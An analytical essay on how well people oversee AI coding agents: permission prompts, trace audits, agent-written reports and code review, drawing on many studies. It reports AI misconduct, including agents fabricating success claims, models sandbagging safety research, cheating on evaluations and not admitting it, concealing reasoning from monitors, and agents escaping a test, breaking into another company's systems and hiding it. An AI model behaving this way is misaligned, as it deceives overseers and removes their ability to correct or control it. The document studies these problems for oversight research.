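Anthropic also ran the same commands through the classifier that reviews actions in auto mode, which blocked 937 of them (89.0%), including 800 that the testers had approved. The testers refused only six of the 116 commands that the classifier missed. If a refusal from either had been enough to stop a command, the detection rate would have risen from 89.0% to 89.6%.

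The testers also did worse in longer sessions. They caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early on and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Even the early figure is below the 20% that Turan assumed for a fully tired reviewer.

The 86.4% miss rate may not apply to working developers. Anthropic sells the classifier and published the experiment to explain why it was making auto mode the default. The testers also would have lost nothing of their own if a command had destroyed the test environment, and some may have approved such a command for that reason. Among the practitioners whom Salerno and colleagues surveyed, 82% said they were more likely to grant permission in a controlled or isolated environment.

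The fall from 17% to 5% also doesn't establish that people became less attentive as they tired. Each person saw only one dangerous command, so the figures compare different people. Someone who approves everything instantly will reach the fiftieth prompt sooner than someone who reads each one. If fast approvers were more common among those who saw the command late, detection would fall even if nobody's attention changed. Anthropic doesn't report how many people were in each group or whether the timing of the dangerous command was random.

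On the other hand, the testers knew they were being evaluated, which might have made them more careful than usual. They also saw prompts for one session, while a developer may see them every day for months.

Anthropic has some evidence from real work, where users have something to lose. It looked at sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged and whose users had agreed to the use of their data, and had a model grade the harm. Among these, 6.3% of sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of sessions in auto mode contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested. But users chose their own mode, and people who approve actions by hand may be doing riskier work, so the difference may not be due to the quality of review.

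The two experiments by outside researchers found lower miss rates:

| Experiment | Reviewers | Bad requests shown to each | Share of bad requests approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1,053 paid testers | 1 per session | 86.4% |
| Hossain and colleagues, conventional prompt | 20 volunteers | 6 of 12 | 55.0% |
| Yan, approval of every action | 34 people outside the software industry | 7 of 18 | 40.3% |

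In the two smaller experiments, at least a third of the requests were bad, so participants had good reason to look for problems. They also answered at most 18 prompts in the main task. Real use is more like Anthropic's experiment, with many prompts and few dangerous ones.

The tasks in the table differ too much to show how much this matters. Yan's excessive actions included a call to the airport to confirm a flight, which 88% approved, and a public post about the user's travels, which 21% approved. Some participants may have been happy with the call even though nobody had asked for it, and approving it is a less serious mistake than approving a clearly dangerous command.

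Willison (2026), in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, accepted that constant approval requests won't produce safe behaviour, but pointed out that the classifier would still let through 11% of the planted commands. This seems a fair reading of the experiment. The exact miss rate for developers at work is unknown, but it would have to be far lower than 86.4% for manual approval to be a dependable safeguard.

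### What developers say about their own care

In the survey by Wu and colleagues, developers who reviewed code carefully were hardly more careful about approving actions. Among them, 61% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the other developers, and a gap that small could easily be due to chance.

How closely developers reviewed an action depended somewhat on its type. Across the whole sample, 21% often let an agent read secrets or other sensitive files without close review, and 36% often let one access the internet or connected tools without it. Developers who said they inspect diffs were more careful with several sensitive types of action, including destructive commands and changes to production settings.

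Developers who knew about the risks were more likely to approve actions without close review. Of those aware of a security or privacy incident, or of a worrying practice involving agents, 70% often did so for some type of action, compared with 43% of those who reported no such awareness. The association remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which might lead people both to hear of more incidents and to approve more actions. Developers of safety-critical systems also approved six of the seven types of action without close review more often than other developers did.

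Approving a familiar, low-risk action without much thought can be sensible, and the survey can't show that learning about incidents makes anyone careless. But many of these developers already know what can go wrong, so the survey is evidence against relying on warnings and training to fix the problem.

Practitioners in the study by Salerno and colleagues gave a somewhat more reassuring account. Of the 107 who answered the questions about permissions, 48% said they read requests carefully, 34% skim them, and 21% approve by default (they could choose more than one answer). About three-quarters said they look more closely at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges, and 64% said they do so for unexpected requests.

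That is a reasonable way to ration attention, but it fails when a dangerous request looks ordinary, as the build command with the malicious package does.

A third of the respondents said they had become less careful over time, and Salerno and colleagues think the true share is probably higher. One interviewee worried about permissions at first but stopped caring after many similar requests. Another said having to click every ten seconds defeated the purpose of working faster.

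Refusing a request may also achieve less than people expect. One interviewee refused several requests from OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, which then stopped asking and continued by another route. The interviewee couldn't tell whether the new route was consistent with the earlier refusals. Users often want an agent to look for another way to finish its task, but the agent can't tell from one refused command whether the user objects to that command or to the whole approach.

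Well before coding agents existed, research found that people pay less attention to security warnings as they see more of them. Psychologists call this weakening response to repetition **habituation**. Wu and colleagues cite a 2015 brain-imaging study of habituation to warnings, which found that changing a warning's appearance reduces the effect. Hossain and colleagues cite older research in which few people read or understood the permission screens shown when they installed a phone app, and in which people accepted consent forms that looked like familiar boilerplate. Like these warnings, permission prompts for coding agents look alike and appear often, and approving them usually has no bad consequences that the user can see.

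### Interrupting the agent instead

Experienced users do not simply stop supervising. In Anthropic's usage data from late 2025 and early 2026, people with fewer than 50 Claude Code sessions turned on full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, this had risen to more than 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns, compared with 5% for people who had used it around ten times. (A turn is a stretch of work between one message from the user and the point where the agent stops.)

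Anthropic interprets this as people switching from approving each step to watching for signs that something has gone wrong. The survey by Wu and colleagues offers some support, as 57% of developers said they watch the agent's output and intervene when needed. However, the higher rate of interruptions may partly reflect the lack of prompts, because someone who approves every step has less need to interrupt an agent that keeps stopping anyway.

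The most common reason for interrupting, at 32%, was to supply missing technical information or a correction, and 17% of interruptions came when the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Watching seems useful for keeping an agent on course, but it offers much less protection against a single bad command, which may finish before anyone has read it. The engineer who sees the log file being sent to an outside website can stop the agent, but the payment key is already on that site.

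### More prompts, worse answers

If people answered permission prompts as reliably as the 2016 account assumes, no matter how often they were asked, a company could get proportionally more protection by adding prompts.

Suppose instead that the billing engineer catches dangerous commands at the rates in Anthropic's experiment, 17% during the first 50 prompts of the day and 5% after that. At 400 prompts a day, with 0.5% of them dangerous, 100 working days would include 200 dangerous commands. About 25 would be among the first 50 prompts of a day, and the engineer would catch about four of them. The engineer would catch about nine of the other 175. Reviewing the later prompts would take seven times as long and stop only about twice as many dangerous commands.

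The real decline may be less steep, given the doubts about who was still answering after 50 prompts. But the experiment, the practitioners' own accounts and the older research on warnings all suggest that asking more often lowers the quality of each answer. The assumption that a person's accuracy doesn't depend on how often they are asked is therefore probably wrong for permission prompts. The assumption that people judge correctly when asked is even weaker, because the testers missed about five in six dangerous commands before they had much time to tire.

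## Auditing the record of a long run

An engineer who audits a trace after the run can see every step instead of one, and doesn't have to decide in 16 seconds. The trace usually contains the person's request, any plan the agent wrote, its commands and file edits, their results, its comments along the way and a closing report. Some traces also include the agent's written reasoning. The surrounding program logs the commands and results, but the agent writes the plan, the comments and the report.

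The main difficulty is length. If the 400 steps in the billing case average 500 characters each, a low estimate for steps that print files and test results, the trace has 200,000 characters, or roughly 35,000 words. Reading it at an ordinary pace would take more than two hours. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, which examines failed runs, leaves out seven traces of over 200,000 characters because neither a person nor a model would read them in one pass.

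Much of the text is also repetitive. In *Failure as a Process* (2026), Zhao, Li and colleagues studied 1,184 failed runs by coding agents on a standard set of command-line tasks. In 24% of them, the agent kept trying to fix the wrong problem after the run could no longer be recovered, typically for another 21 steps. In another 15%, it kept repeating an approach that had already failed.

### Errors that surface late

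For each failed run, Zhao and colleagues identified the error that decided the outcome, the point after which the agent never recovered, and the first visible sign of trouble. A model drafted these labels, and two people checked them against the whole trace. In half of the runs, the agent had made the decisive error by step 7 and was past recovery by about step 12. The first visible sign typically came around step 16.

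In one run, the agent's command to move into a project's folder failed at step 2 without an error message. The agent assumed the command had worked and built an entire website in the wrong folder. The first error message appeared at step 23. A reviewer reading in order would probably see nothing wrong at step 2, and would have to work back through 21 steps if they started from the error message instead. Automated readers have similar trouble with early errors. The automated reader in *TrajAudit* (2026) located 54–57% of errors in the middle of a run but only 19–26% of those in the first fifth.

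Whether a step is wrong often depends on an earlier step. A run of 27 steps, the median for the failed runs, contains 351 pairs of steps, while a run of 400 contains 79,800. No auditor compares every pair, and the difficulty of choosing which ones to compare grows much faster than the length of the trace.

An error in the record doesn't necessarily mean the result is bad. In 71% of the successful runs, the agent made at least one error and recovered. The agents in this study used models from 2025 and passed only 19–45% of the tasks, depending on the model and the program around it, so the exact step numbers may not apply to current agents.

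### Three studies of people checking an agent's work

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies that directly tested whether people can find errors in a trace. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company. The agent, Magentic-UI, browses the web, runs code and handles files. Most of the tasks were questions about information on websites, so the results apply to code only by analogy.

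The first study looked at how people check the agent's work with the existing display. Participants ran three tasks at once. Among the attempts that finished, person and agent together got one of nine pizza orders wrong, five of ten tuna recipe searches, and ten of twelve calculations of a family's savings from annual aquarium passes. In six of the aquarium runs, the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it. Three participants noticed, but none of them reached the right answer. In the failed pizza order, the participant believed a log entry that three items were in the cart, although the browser had added only two.

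Nine participants found the text, plans or screenshots too long, repetitive or hard to understand. Some noticed a problem and accepted it. One saw that the agent wasn't using the official website but decided to trust it anyway, and another was happy with five of the six recipes. Knowingly accepting a flaw is different from missing an error, and misses are hard to count when people change their minds about what they want.

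The second study compared three summaries of a finished run. A flowchart showed the agent's actions in order. The citation design gave a short justification of the answer, linked to screenshots. The specification design listed the requirements for a correct answer and the assumptions the agent had made. The researchers prepared the summaries by hand. Participants judged whether the agent's answer was correct, with the full trace still available.

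| Summary | Correct judgements of wrong answers | Correct judgements of right answers | Average time on wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 92% | 7.1 minutes |
| Citation | 52% | 83% | 4.9 minutes |
| Specification | 65% | 100% | 9.0 minutes |

The ranking is weak evidence, because each summary came with different questions and the gap between 39% and 65% is six judgements out of 23. The participants' explanations are more useful. Six participants accepted a wrong answer because the agent's process looked reasonable. A flowchart makes a sensible approach easy to see, but it can hide a mistake in carrying out one of the steps.

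For the final study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues combined the specification with the full trace. Clicking a requirement or assumption took the reader to the relevant text and screenshot. Twelve new participants each judged four answers with this interface and four with the ordinary trace. Half the answers were wrong, and participants had about five minutes for each.

| Result | Ordinary trace | New interface | Effect size (g) | 95% interval for g |
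|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 73% | 77% | 0.18 | −0.52 to 0.94 |
| Time per answer | 233 seconds | 221 seconds | −0.29 | −1.95 to 1.26 |
| Time when participants caught a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds | −0.65 | −1.54 to 0.12 |
| Confidence when they missed one (scale of 1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 | 0.85 | 0.01 to 1.88 |

### How much 12 participants can show

The effect size here is Hedges' g, which expresses the difference between two averages in standard deviations (a measure of how much individual results vary):

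g = J × (M_new − M_old) / s,

where M_new and M_old are the averages, s is the standard deviation and J is a correction slightly below 1 for small samples. When participants caught a wrong answer, the new interface saved them 41 seconds. Dividing by a standard deviation of about 62 seconds gives −0.67, and the correction brings this to −0.65. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large.

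The intervals are more informative than the labels. The interval for the speedup in catching errors includes zero and a slight slowdown. The interval for accuracy runs from a medium-sized harm to a large benefit, so the study found "no meaningful gain" but did not rule one out. With 12 people who each use both interfaces, an effect must be about 0.9 standard deviations for a standard significance test to have an 80% chance of detecting it. Only the interval for confidence after a missed error excludes zero, and it does so narrowly.

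The reported averages imply that participants accepted 11 of 24 wrong answers with the ordinary trace and the same number with the new interface. The four-point difference in accuracy comes entirely from two right answers that participants rejected when they used the ordinary trace. So the new interface didn't help participants catch more wrong answers, and they felt surer of the answers they should have rejected.

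One likely reason is that the checklist relied on the agent's own account, so a requirement the agent wrongly reported meeting still got a green tick. Participants could also search the web, and many did the task themselves instead of relying on the trace, which may have reduced the difference between the two interfaces. Several said they wouldn't go to that trouble in everyday use.

A miss rate of 46% is still high for people whose only job was to judge the answer. At five minutes per answer, though, this was a test of quick audits, and it is weak evidence of what someone would find in two hours.

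### What closing reports leave out

Many developers don't read the full trace. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) cites interviews with 17 developers who mostly relied on spot checks and rules of thumb. The closing report is the quickest thing to read, and it is written by the agent under review.

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich analysed 5,851 recorded sessions from developers' own projects, most of them with Claude Code, to find out how these reports relate to the work. A typical session had 59 actions and a report with four claims. On average, a report referred to 9.4% of the actions.

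That number understates how much the reports covered, because the method matches each claim to at most one action. "Updated the billing code" counts as one action even if it covers 20 edits, so a report with four claims could be matched to at most four of 59 actions, or 7%. But the reports also contained little information for reconstructing the other actions. When a model read only the report and tried to list the kinds of action the agent had taken, it scored 0.20, where 1 is a perfect reconstruction.

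A report that leaves out many of the agent's actions isn't much of a warning sign, either. In sessions where the developer later changed or removed the agent's code, reports left out only 1.6 percentage points more of the actions than in other sessions.

False claims are a more serious problem. In one report, the agent claimed that all tests passed, but it had only searched the test files and never run them. In another, it claimed to have pushed its changes to the shared repository, but the log contained no such command. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich don't treat these as lies, since the agent may have believed its claims were true.

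They also tried to measure how common unsupported claims were by having a model judge them. The model rated 35% of claims unsupported, but it agreed with a human coder on only 56% of 99 test claims, so they drew no conclusion from the figure. The human coder found no support for 63 of the 99, while the model found none for 33. The true rate may be well above 35%, but the 99 claims can't be used to estimate it because they were not a simple random sample.

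Reports also tended to drift towards the agent's original plan. The further an agent departed from its plan, the more the order of events in its report resembled the plan rather than the log (rank correlation 0.55). The comparison used only six broad types of action, and both measures depended on the same log, which could account for part of the correlation. Still, a reviewer shouldn't take a report that matches the plan as evidence that the agent followed it.

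Agents abandoned 28% of their planned steps on average, but developers were no more likely to change the code afterwards when the agent had departed further from its plan.

An agent's reports may be least reliable when a run has gone badly. In 26% of the failed runs that Zhao and colleagues studied, the agent claimed success on fabricated evidence, usually starting at or after the point where it could no longer recover. OpenAI found the newer GPT-6.2 Astra more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave known obstacles out of its reports, according to company safety documentation quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026).

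Asking the agent directly doesn't reliably reveal cheating. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested five leading models on cybersecurity tasks and found that all of them sometimes cheated. When asked afterwards, they both said what they had done and called it wrong less than half the time, as reported in Help Net Security's *AI models cheat on cybersecurity evaluations, then fail to admit it* (2026).

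The log makes some claims quick to check. To test "all tests pass", an auditor can look for the command that ran the tests, confirm that it came after the last edit and read the result. That takes a minute or two even in a 400-step trace. Checking claims this way doesn't uncover problems that the agent's report leaves out.

### Contrary evidence that nobody used

The trace often contains what an auditor would need to find such a problem. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* covers 95 failed runs by multi-agent systems, mostly on question answering. In 68 of them (72%), something in the trace contradicted the error before the failure became visible. Agents acted on this evidence in seven of those 68 runs, but in 60 (88%) no agent did. In 41 of the 60, the agents had received the evidence but never mentioned it, and in the other 19 they acknowledged it and carried on. One agent checking a list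 of gyms noted that the distances were "simulated" but still reported the gyms as verified.

In the larger of the two collections studied, the median error occurred 18% of the way through a run, and the median gap between error and visible failure was 67% of the run. At those medians, the error in the 400-step billing case would occur at about step 72 and the failure would appear about 270 steps later.

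This looks encouraging for a human auditor, who could catch many failures from the trace alone. Suppose the billing agent assumes at step 72 that the payment provider never retries a request, but a log file it opened at step 50 shows two requests with the same payment number. An auditor who connects the two steps can reject the fix without running any code.

But the study worked backwards from known failures, whereas an auditor doesn't know whether a run failed or which of the agent's many assumptions to doubt. A model labelled each run with access to the failure. The researchers had no people apply the same protocol, but they did compare the model's labels with existing human labels for 88 runs. In 59% of those, the model placed the start of the error within one step of the mistake that people had marked as decisive. According to the model's labels, human review would have reached the error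 in only a third of the runs and was never the most direct remedy.

The study also included no successful runs, so it can't show whether contrary evidence distinguishes bad runs from good ones. Zhao and colleagues give a partial answer. They found error signals in 72% of failed runs and 74% of successful ones, so an auditor learns almost nothing from the presence of an error message. But agents responded to at least one signal in 92% of successful runs, compared with 37% of failed runs before the point of no return. The comparison somewhat favours the successful runs because they had no such cutoff, but the gap is large.

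An auditor with limited time should therefore probably look for warnings the agent ignored and assumptions it never tested, rather than judge whether the process seems reasonable. An agent can reason well from a false assumption, and false assumptions were the most common cause of failure in the coding runs, at 31%.

### Displays that help people find things

Some displays do make traces easier to use. In *AgentGUI*, Zhao, Sohn and colleagues (2026) built an interface that separates an agent's reasoning, commands and results, shows how long the agent spent on each activity, and gives quick access to the files it produced. They compared it with the standard dashboard for the same agent, Hermes.

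Eight participants each answered 14 or 15 questions about one run in AgentGUI and a similar number about a different run in the dashboard. The questions covered what the agent had done, where the time went, which files it had produced, which commands it had run and what had gone wrong. Participants took 38% less time per question with AgentGUI than with the dashboard (90 seconds compared with 145). They were also more accurate with AgentGUI (93% compared with 80%), although part of that difference comes from one participant who scored 50% with the dashboard.

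The study had only eight participants, but each used both interfaces, and the researchers varied the order of the interfaces and the assignment of runs. On questions about time, all eight were faster with AgentGUI, which gives the lowest p-value the test can produce with eight people. A more serious limitation than the sample size is that the researchers wrote both the questions and the interface, and told participants where to find the relevant information.

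AgentGUI helped people who already had a specific question. In the final Magentic-UI study, participants first had to work out what could be wrong, and better navigation didn't help them catch more errors. The two results are compatible. A display that lists all network commands would help an engineer who wants to know whether the billing agent sent anything to an outside site, but an engineer who hasn't thought of that question could read the same list and see only routine debugging.

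A display can also make some of the connections between steps for the reader. The best permission prompt that Hossain and colleagues tested linked the relevant earlier steps, and people approved fewer unsafe requests with it than with a conventional prompt. But something has to identify those steps first. If it misses them or relies on the agent's account, the display may reassure the reader about a bad run, as the green ticks probably did.

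### Reasoning that never reaches the trace

An agent's written reasoning can help an auditor work out why the agent took a step, but providers already withhold some of that reasoning. According to *Beyond Training* (2026), as of May 2026 OpenAI gave customers only summaries of its models' reasoning, and some Anthropic models omitted their reasoning by default.

A more basic problem is that models need to write less of it. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reports that several properties that make it possible to monitor AI systems are weakening. The accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026), adds that some are weakening faster than AISI had expected.

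In one test, models had to solve mathematics problems without writing down any working. GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, compared with about six minutes for the earlier models tested, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). Mathematics differs from coding, but deciding to skip a test or hide a failed step probably takes much less than 40 minutes of thought, so an agent could do it without leaving any reasoning for an auditor to read.

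Recent models are also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, although they still struggle to do so over tens of thousands of words. AISI tested this only with explicit instructions and has no figures on how often it happens in ordinary use. OpenAI has warned that GPT-6 Astra is more likely than earlier models to deliberately conceal or disguise its reasoning, which makes its work harder for people to evaluate afterwards (Bensinger, 2026, *OpenAI launches Astra, its most advanced AI model yet*).

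A single trace may reveal little, as a case from OpenAI's own research shows. Its researchers noticed that GPT-6 Astra abandoned working solutions on safety research tasks and reported obstacles that didn't exist or that it had caused itself. In most of these sessions, the written reasoning contained no obvious decision to underperform, according to OpenAI's account, quoted in Mowshowitz's *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks* (2026). The researchers then gave the model matched coding tasks. It met about 10% of the hidden criteria when the work was presented as safety research and about 16% when it was presented as improving AI capabilities, a difference nobody could find by reading one run.

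Showing a reviewer more of an agent's reasoning doesn't always help. In one AISI simulation, a model that checked other agents' traces missed 19% of violations when it saw only the actions and 51% when it also saw the full reasoning, according to Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026). People might be harder to persuade, but the participants who accepted wrong answers because the process looked reasonable made a similar mistake.

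The log of commands and results is a firmer basis for an audit, provided the agent can't alter it. Bensinger reports that in July 2026, OpenAI agents that had escaped from a test and broken into another company's systems also tried to hide what they had done. Even an intact log doesn't record the agent's motives. If the billing agent deletes a failing test, the log will show the deletion, but the auditor may be unable to tell whether the agent thought the test was out of date or wanted the remaining tests to pass.

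## Finding defects in large changes

A diff is usually much shorter than the trace of the run that produced it, but it leaves out nearly all of the program around the changed lines. A reviewer looking for defects has to supply that context, which often takes longer than reading the diff.

A reviewer of the 1,200-line fix for the billing bug first has to work out what the change is meant to do. There are at least three ways to deal with double charges: stop retrying after a timeout, give both requests the same payment number so that the provider ignores the second, or refund the extra charge later. Each can go wrong in its own way, so it's hard to judge a line without knowing which approach it belongs to.

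The reviewer also has to trace effects outside the changed lines. Suppose a payment function that used to report an error after a timeout now reports "pending". A shipping program in a file the agent never touched treats everything except an error as a completed payment, so the company ships goods that haven't been paid for. Every line of the diff may look right, because the defect only appears when the new code runs with code outside the diff.

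Missing changes are even harder to notice. If a separate nightly job also charges subscribers, and the agent didn't know about it, subscribers will keep paying twice. The job doesn't appear in the diff, so the reviewer has to know about it already or think of searching for other code that charges cards.

### Why effort can grow faster than size

Any two changed parts of a program can affect each other, as can any two steps of a trace, and n parts form n(n − 1)/2 pairs. Suppose the billing diff changes 30 functions of 40 lines each, which form 435 pairs. A diff twice as long, with 60 functions, has 1,770 pairs, about four times as many.

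Most pairs of functions in a large diff do not interact. In well-organised code, each function depends on only a few others, so the number of interactions grows roughly in proportion to the length of the diff. But a reviewer has to know the code to tell which pairs interact, so the number a newcomer has to consider is closer to the total number of pairs.

Splitting the larger diff into two pull requests doesn't remove the problem. Each half has 435 pairs, and the other 900 span both halves. Whoever reviews the second half has to check those 900 or assume they're fine.

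The formula also leaves out unchanged code. If unchanged code calls each of the 30 functions from five places, the reviewer has 150 more places to consider.

### Research on review speed and size

Research on code review speed predates coding agents. Kemerer and Paulk (2009), in *The Impact of Design and Code Reviews on Software Quality*, analysed two sets of records, covering 371 and 246 programs. The developers used the Personal Software Process, in which they log their own time and defects and review their own work. Kemerer and Paulk found that review speed affected the share of defects removed, even after they adjusted for differences in ability. At the recommended speed of 200 lines an hour or less, code reviews found more than half of the defects.

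At 200 lines an hour, half the speed assumed for the billing case, the diff would take six hours instead of three, and ten such diffs would take 60. Even then, the reviewer might miss almost half of the defects. The developers in the study had an advantage over someone reviewing an agent's work, since they had written the programs and knew what each part was for. But authors may overlook mistakes that follow from their own assumptions.

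The common advice to review no more than 200 to 400 lines at a time has weaker support. In a software vendor's case study published on CM Crossroads, reviewers found fewer defects per line as changes got longer. The study recommended reviewing 200 lines at a time and never more than 400, at a speed below 500 lines an hour. A blog post by Conley quotes what appears to be the same study, in which reviewers who went faster than 450 lines an hour found fewer defects per line than average in 87% of cases.

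The number of defects found per line is weak evidence of how many the reviewer missed, because long changes may contain a lot of routine code with few defects to find. Finding more defects could also cause slower reviews, rather than result from them, because the reviewer has to stop and write up each one. Kemerer and Paulk's measure is better because it compares the defects that reviewers found with all known defects, although it leaves out defects that nobody ever found.

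### Understanding the change

These studies measured speed and results, but not what reviewers found difficult. *Expectations, Outcomes, and Challenges Of Modern Code Review* (Bacchelli and Bird, 2013) studied those difficulties at Microsoft by observing and interviewing 17 developers, sorting 570 review comments by topic, and surveying 165 managers and 873 programmers.

Finding defects was the main reason for code review for 44% of managers and 44% of programmers. But only 14% of review comments were about defects, compared with 29% about improvements such as making code more readable or removing unused lines. Of the 78 comments about defects, 65 were about logic errors, mostly simple ones such as an overlooked corner case, and only six raised a high-level problem.

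The small number of comments about defects doesn't by itself show that reviewers missed many, because nobody knew how many the changes contained. The interviews are better evidence. Developers said their main difficulty was understanding the change, especially the reason for it. Some admitted that they looked for obvious bugs when they didn't know the code. One senior developer had seen many reviews in which someone commented on formatting but missed security problems.

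The survey supports this explanation. Programmers rated finding defects as the purpose of code review that requires the most understanding of a change, well ahead of improving the code. Most (91%) said that unfamiliar files take longer to review, and 82% said that reviewers who know the files give different feedback, which they mainly described as deeper and more detailed.

When Microsoft's reviewers did not understand a change, they read the description, ran the code or emailed the author. In 20–40% of cases they went to talk to someone in person.

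### An experiment on complexity and AI labels

In a controlled experiment, researchers know which changes are wrong and can vary how hard the code is to understand. Singh, Sovrano and colleagues (2026), in *The Effect of Complexity and Provenance on Code Review Decisions*, had 385 developers review a set of changes and decide whether to accept a proposed revision. A revision is an edit that someone offers in response to a reviewer's comment, and review platforms let people accept one with a single click. Some participants saw simple code and others saw complex code, and a label attributed the revision to a person or an AI.

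Participants accepted incorrect revisions more often when the code was complex. There was no statistical evidence that the label affected their decisions or changed the effect of complexity.

Singh and colleagues predicted that reviewers would become less cautious when they understand less, because people under mental load tend to rely on quick judgements and accept whatever suggestion is in front of them. If the same thing happens with whole diffs, reviewers will approve more bad code in the cases where review matters most.

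However, complex code isn't the same as a large change. The participants also knew which edit to judge, while someone reviewing 1,200 lines first has to find the suspicious edit. The result for the label is weaker than the one for complexity, because failing to detect an effect doesn't show that there is none.

### What reviewers say about AI-written changes

Practitioners say that authorship affects how much evidence they require before approving a pull request. In *Plausible Is Not Enough*, Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026) surveyed 239 people from 31 countries, asking each the same questions about pull requests by human developers and pull requests generated mainly by AI. For the AI-generated ones, 61.1% said they require more evidence, 27.6% about the same and 11.3% less.

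| Answer | Human-written | AI-written |
|---|---|---|
| *Most often enough to approve* | | |
| Tests that cover the risky behaviour | 41.0% | 23.8% |
| Own reasoning through the critical cases | 28.5% | 55.2% |
| *Usual response to a doubt they can't resolve in time* | | |
| Ask for specific evidence | 44.7% | 28.7% |
| Approve and record the doubt | 19.8% | 5.5% |
| Block until someone resolves it | 19.4% | 43.9% |
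| *Reasons to stop and ask for more information* | | |
| Missing or weak tests | 47.7% | 46.9% |
| Unclear ownership | 14.6% | 29.3% |

In the terms of the 2016 account, these reviewers say they rely less on a proxy, the tests, and more on something close to a true evaluation when the author is an AI. More of them said they run or inspect tests to check difficult logic in AI-written changes (65.0%, compared with 52.1% for human-written ones), but fewer treat a pass as sufficient. More also said they rewrite some of the logic themselves to check it (20.5% compared with 11.1%).

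Reasoning through every critical case also takes the most effort of these options, and it requires the kind of understanding that Microsoft's reviewers found hardest to get.

People may be less strict in practice than they say. Each question about human-written changes appeared above its AI version on the same page, so the contrast was obvious. Respondents may also have imagined larger or riskier changes when they thought about AI. And blocking a change at work delays a colleague, which saying so in a questionnaire doesn't.

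### What happens when researchers watch

Experiments that measured behaviour give a less consistent picture. Tang and colleagues (2024) recorded the eye movements and editing actions of 28 participants as they checked and repaired code from a language model. According to *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, participants who knew a model had written the code searched and verified more and repaired it better, but also had a higher mental workload. The study took place in a laboratory and used short pieces of code.

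Rahman and colleagues also cite an experiment by Huang and colleagues, who used eye tracking and brain imaging while 37 students reviewed pull requests labelled as the work of a man, a woman or a machine. The students accepted the machine-labelled ones slightly less often, but the machine was an automated repair tool that predated language models.

A label made people check more in one study, made them accept slightly less in another, and had no detectable effect in the largest. These effects are much smaller than the difference in the survey, where the share who would block a doubtful change more than doubled. Rahman and colleagues point out that the experiments and the survey measured different things. An experimental label changes only the stated source of the code, whereas people thinking about real AI-written changes may also consider whether they trust the tests and whether anyone can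 explain the code.

That could reconcile the results, but other evidence also suggests that practice is looser than the stated standard. Dhanorkar and colleagues, cited by Wu and colleagues, found that developers had trouble reviewing unfamiliar code from agents and sometimes relied on passing tests as evidence that it was correct. Repository studies have found that AI-generated code goes through more rounds of human review than human-written code, but also that many agent pull requests get no human review.

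### Comments that point outside the diff

Review comments are one of the few ways to measure how often reviewers look beyond the changed lines. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (Farrag, 2026) examined 92,042 comments that people left on agents' pull requests in 2,034 public repositories. A program checked whether any name in each comment referred to existing code that the pull request had not changed. One comment consisted only of an instruction to use a particular helper function, which already existed in a file the agent hadn't touched.

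Comments of this kind made up 6.5% of the total. When Farrag looked up the same names in unrelated repositories of similar size, only 1.1–1.4% of comments matched by chance. In a check of 600 comments, about 82% of the references the program flagged on agents' pull requests were right, but it found only about 59% of the genuine references. Correcting for both errors gives a true share of around 9%.

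Reviewers pointed to outside code more often in larger repositories. For each tenfold increase in the number of code files, the odds that a comment did so rose by a factor of 1.35 (95% interval 1.15 to 1.59). That would raise a share of 6.5% to about 8.6%. Most of the rise seems to come between small repositories and those with a few thousand code files. Beyond that, the estimates are too imprecise to show whether the rise continues.

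Farrag considers two explanations. A larger repository may contain more helpers and conventions for reviewers to mention, or contributors may see a smaller part of a larger codebase, so reviewers have to point out more of what they missed. The second explanation predicts a steeper rise for contributors who know the project less, but among human contributors, project members and outsiders differed little.

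The comments also show only the connections that reviewers noticed and wrote down. A reviewer who traces ten callers of a function and finds nothing wrong may not leave a comment, and one who never thinks to check the callers won't leave one either. The study is therefore good evidence that reviewers need knowledge from outside the diff, but it can't show how often they lack it.

### How much of the difficulty is particular to agents

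Farrag made the same measurements on human pull requests in 1,845 of the repositories. Some of the pull requests counted as human may have been written by agents without any visible marker, which would make the two groups look more alike. For each tenfold increase in size, the odds of pointing to outside code rose by a factor of 1.41 for human pull requests and 1.40 for agent pull requests. In the comparison Farrag had planned in advance, which adjusts for differences between repositories, the odds rose slightly more steeply for agents, but the difference was just inside the range set as negligible. It disappeared in some other versions of the analysis.

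Most of the other evidence also suggests that any large or unfamiliar change is difficult to review, whether a human or an AI wrote it. In 2012, reviewers at Microsoft struggled to understand changes by their colleagues. Farrag cites a 2015 study by Bosu and colleagues in which the share of useful review comments fell as changes touched more files. In the survey by Rahman and colleagues, the technical reasons for stopping a review were about equally common for human and AI authors.

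The clearest difference between reviewing human-written and AI-generated changes is whom the reviewer can ask about the code. In the survey, 70.9% of respondents said they ask the author to clarify difficult logic in human-written changes, but only 50.0% said they ask the person who prompted the AI when the change is AI-generated. That person may never have read the code. The reviewer can ask the agent instead, but would have to check its answers against the code because agents sometimes make false claims about their own work.

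Agents also weaken some of the cues reviewers use to decide where to look closely. Among respondents, 77.9% said a human author's track record influenced their initial trust. Reviewers have less of this information for an AI-written change, and several respondents complained that generated code looks correct when it isn't.

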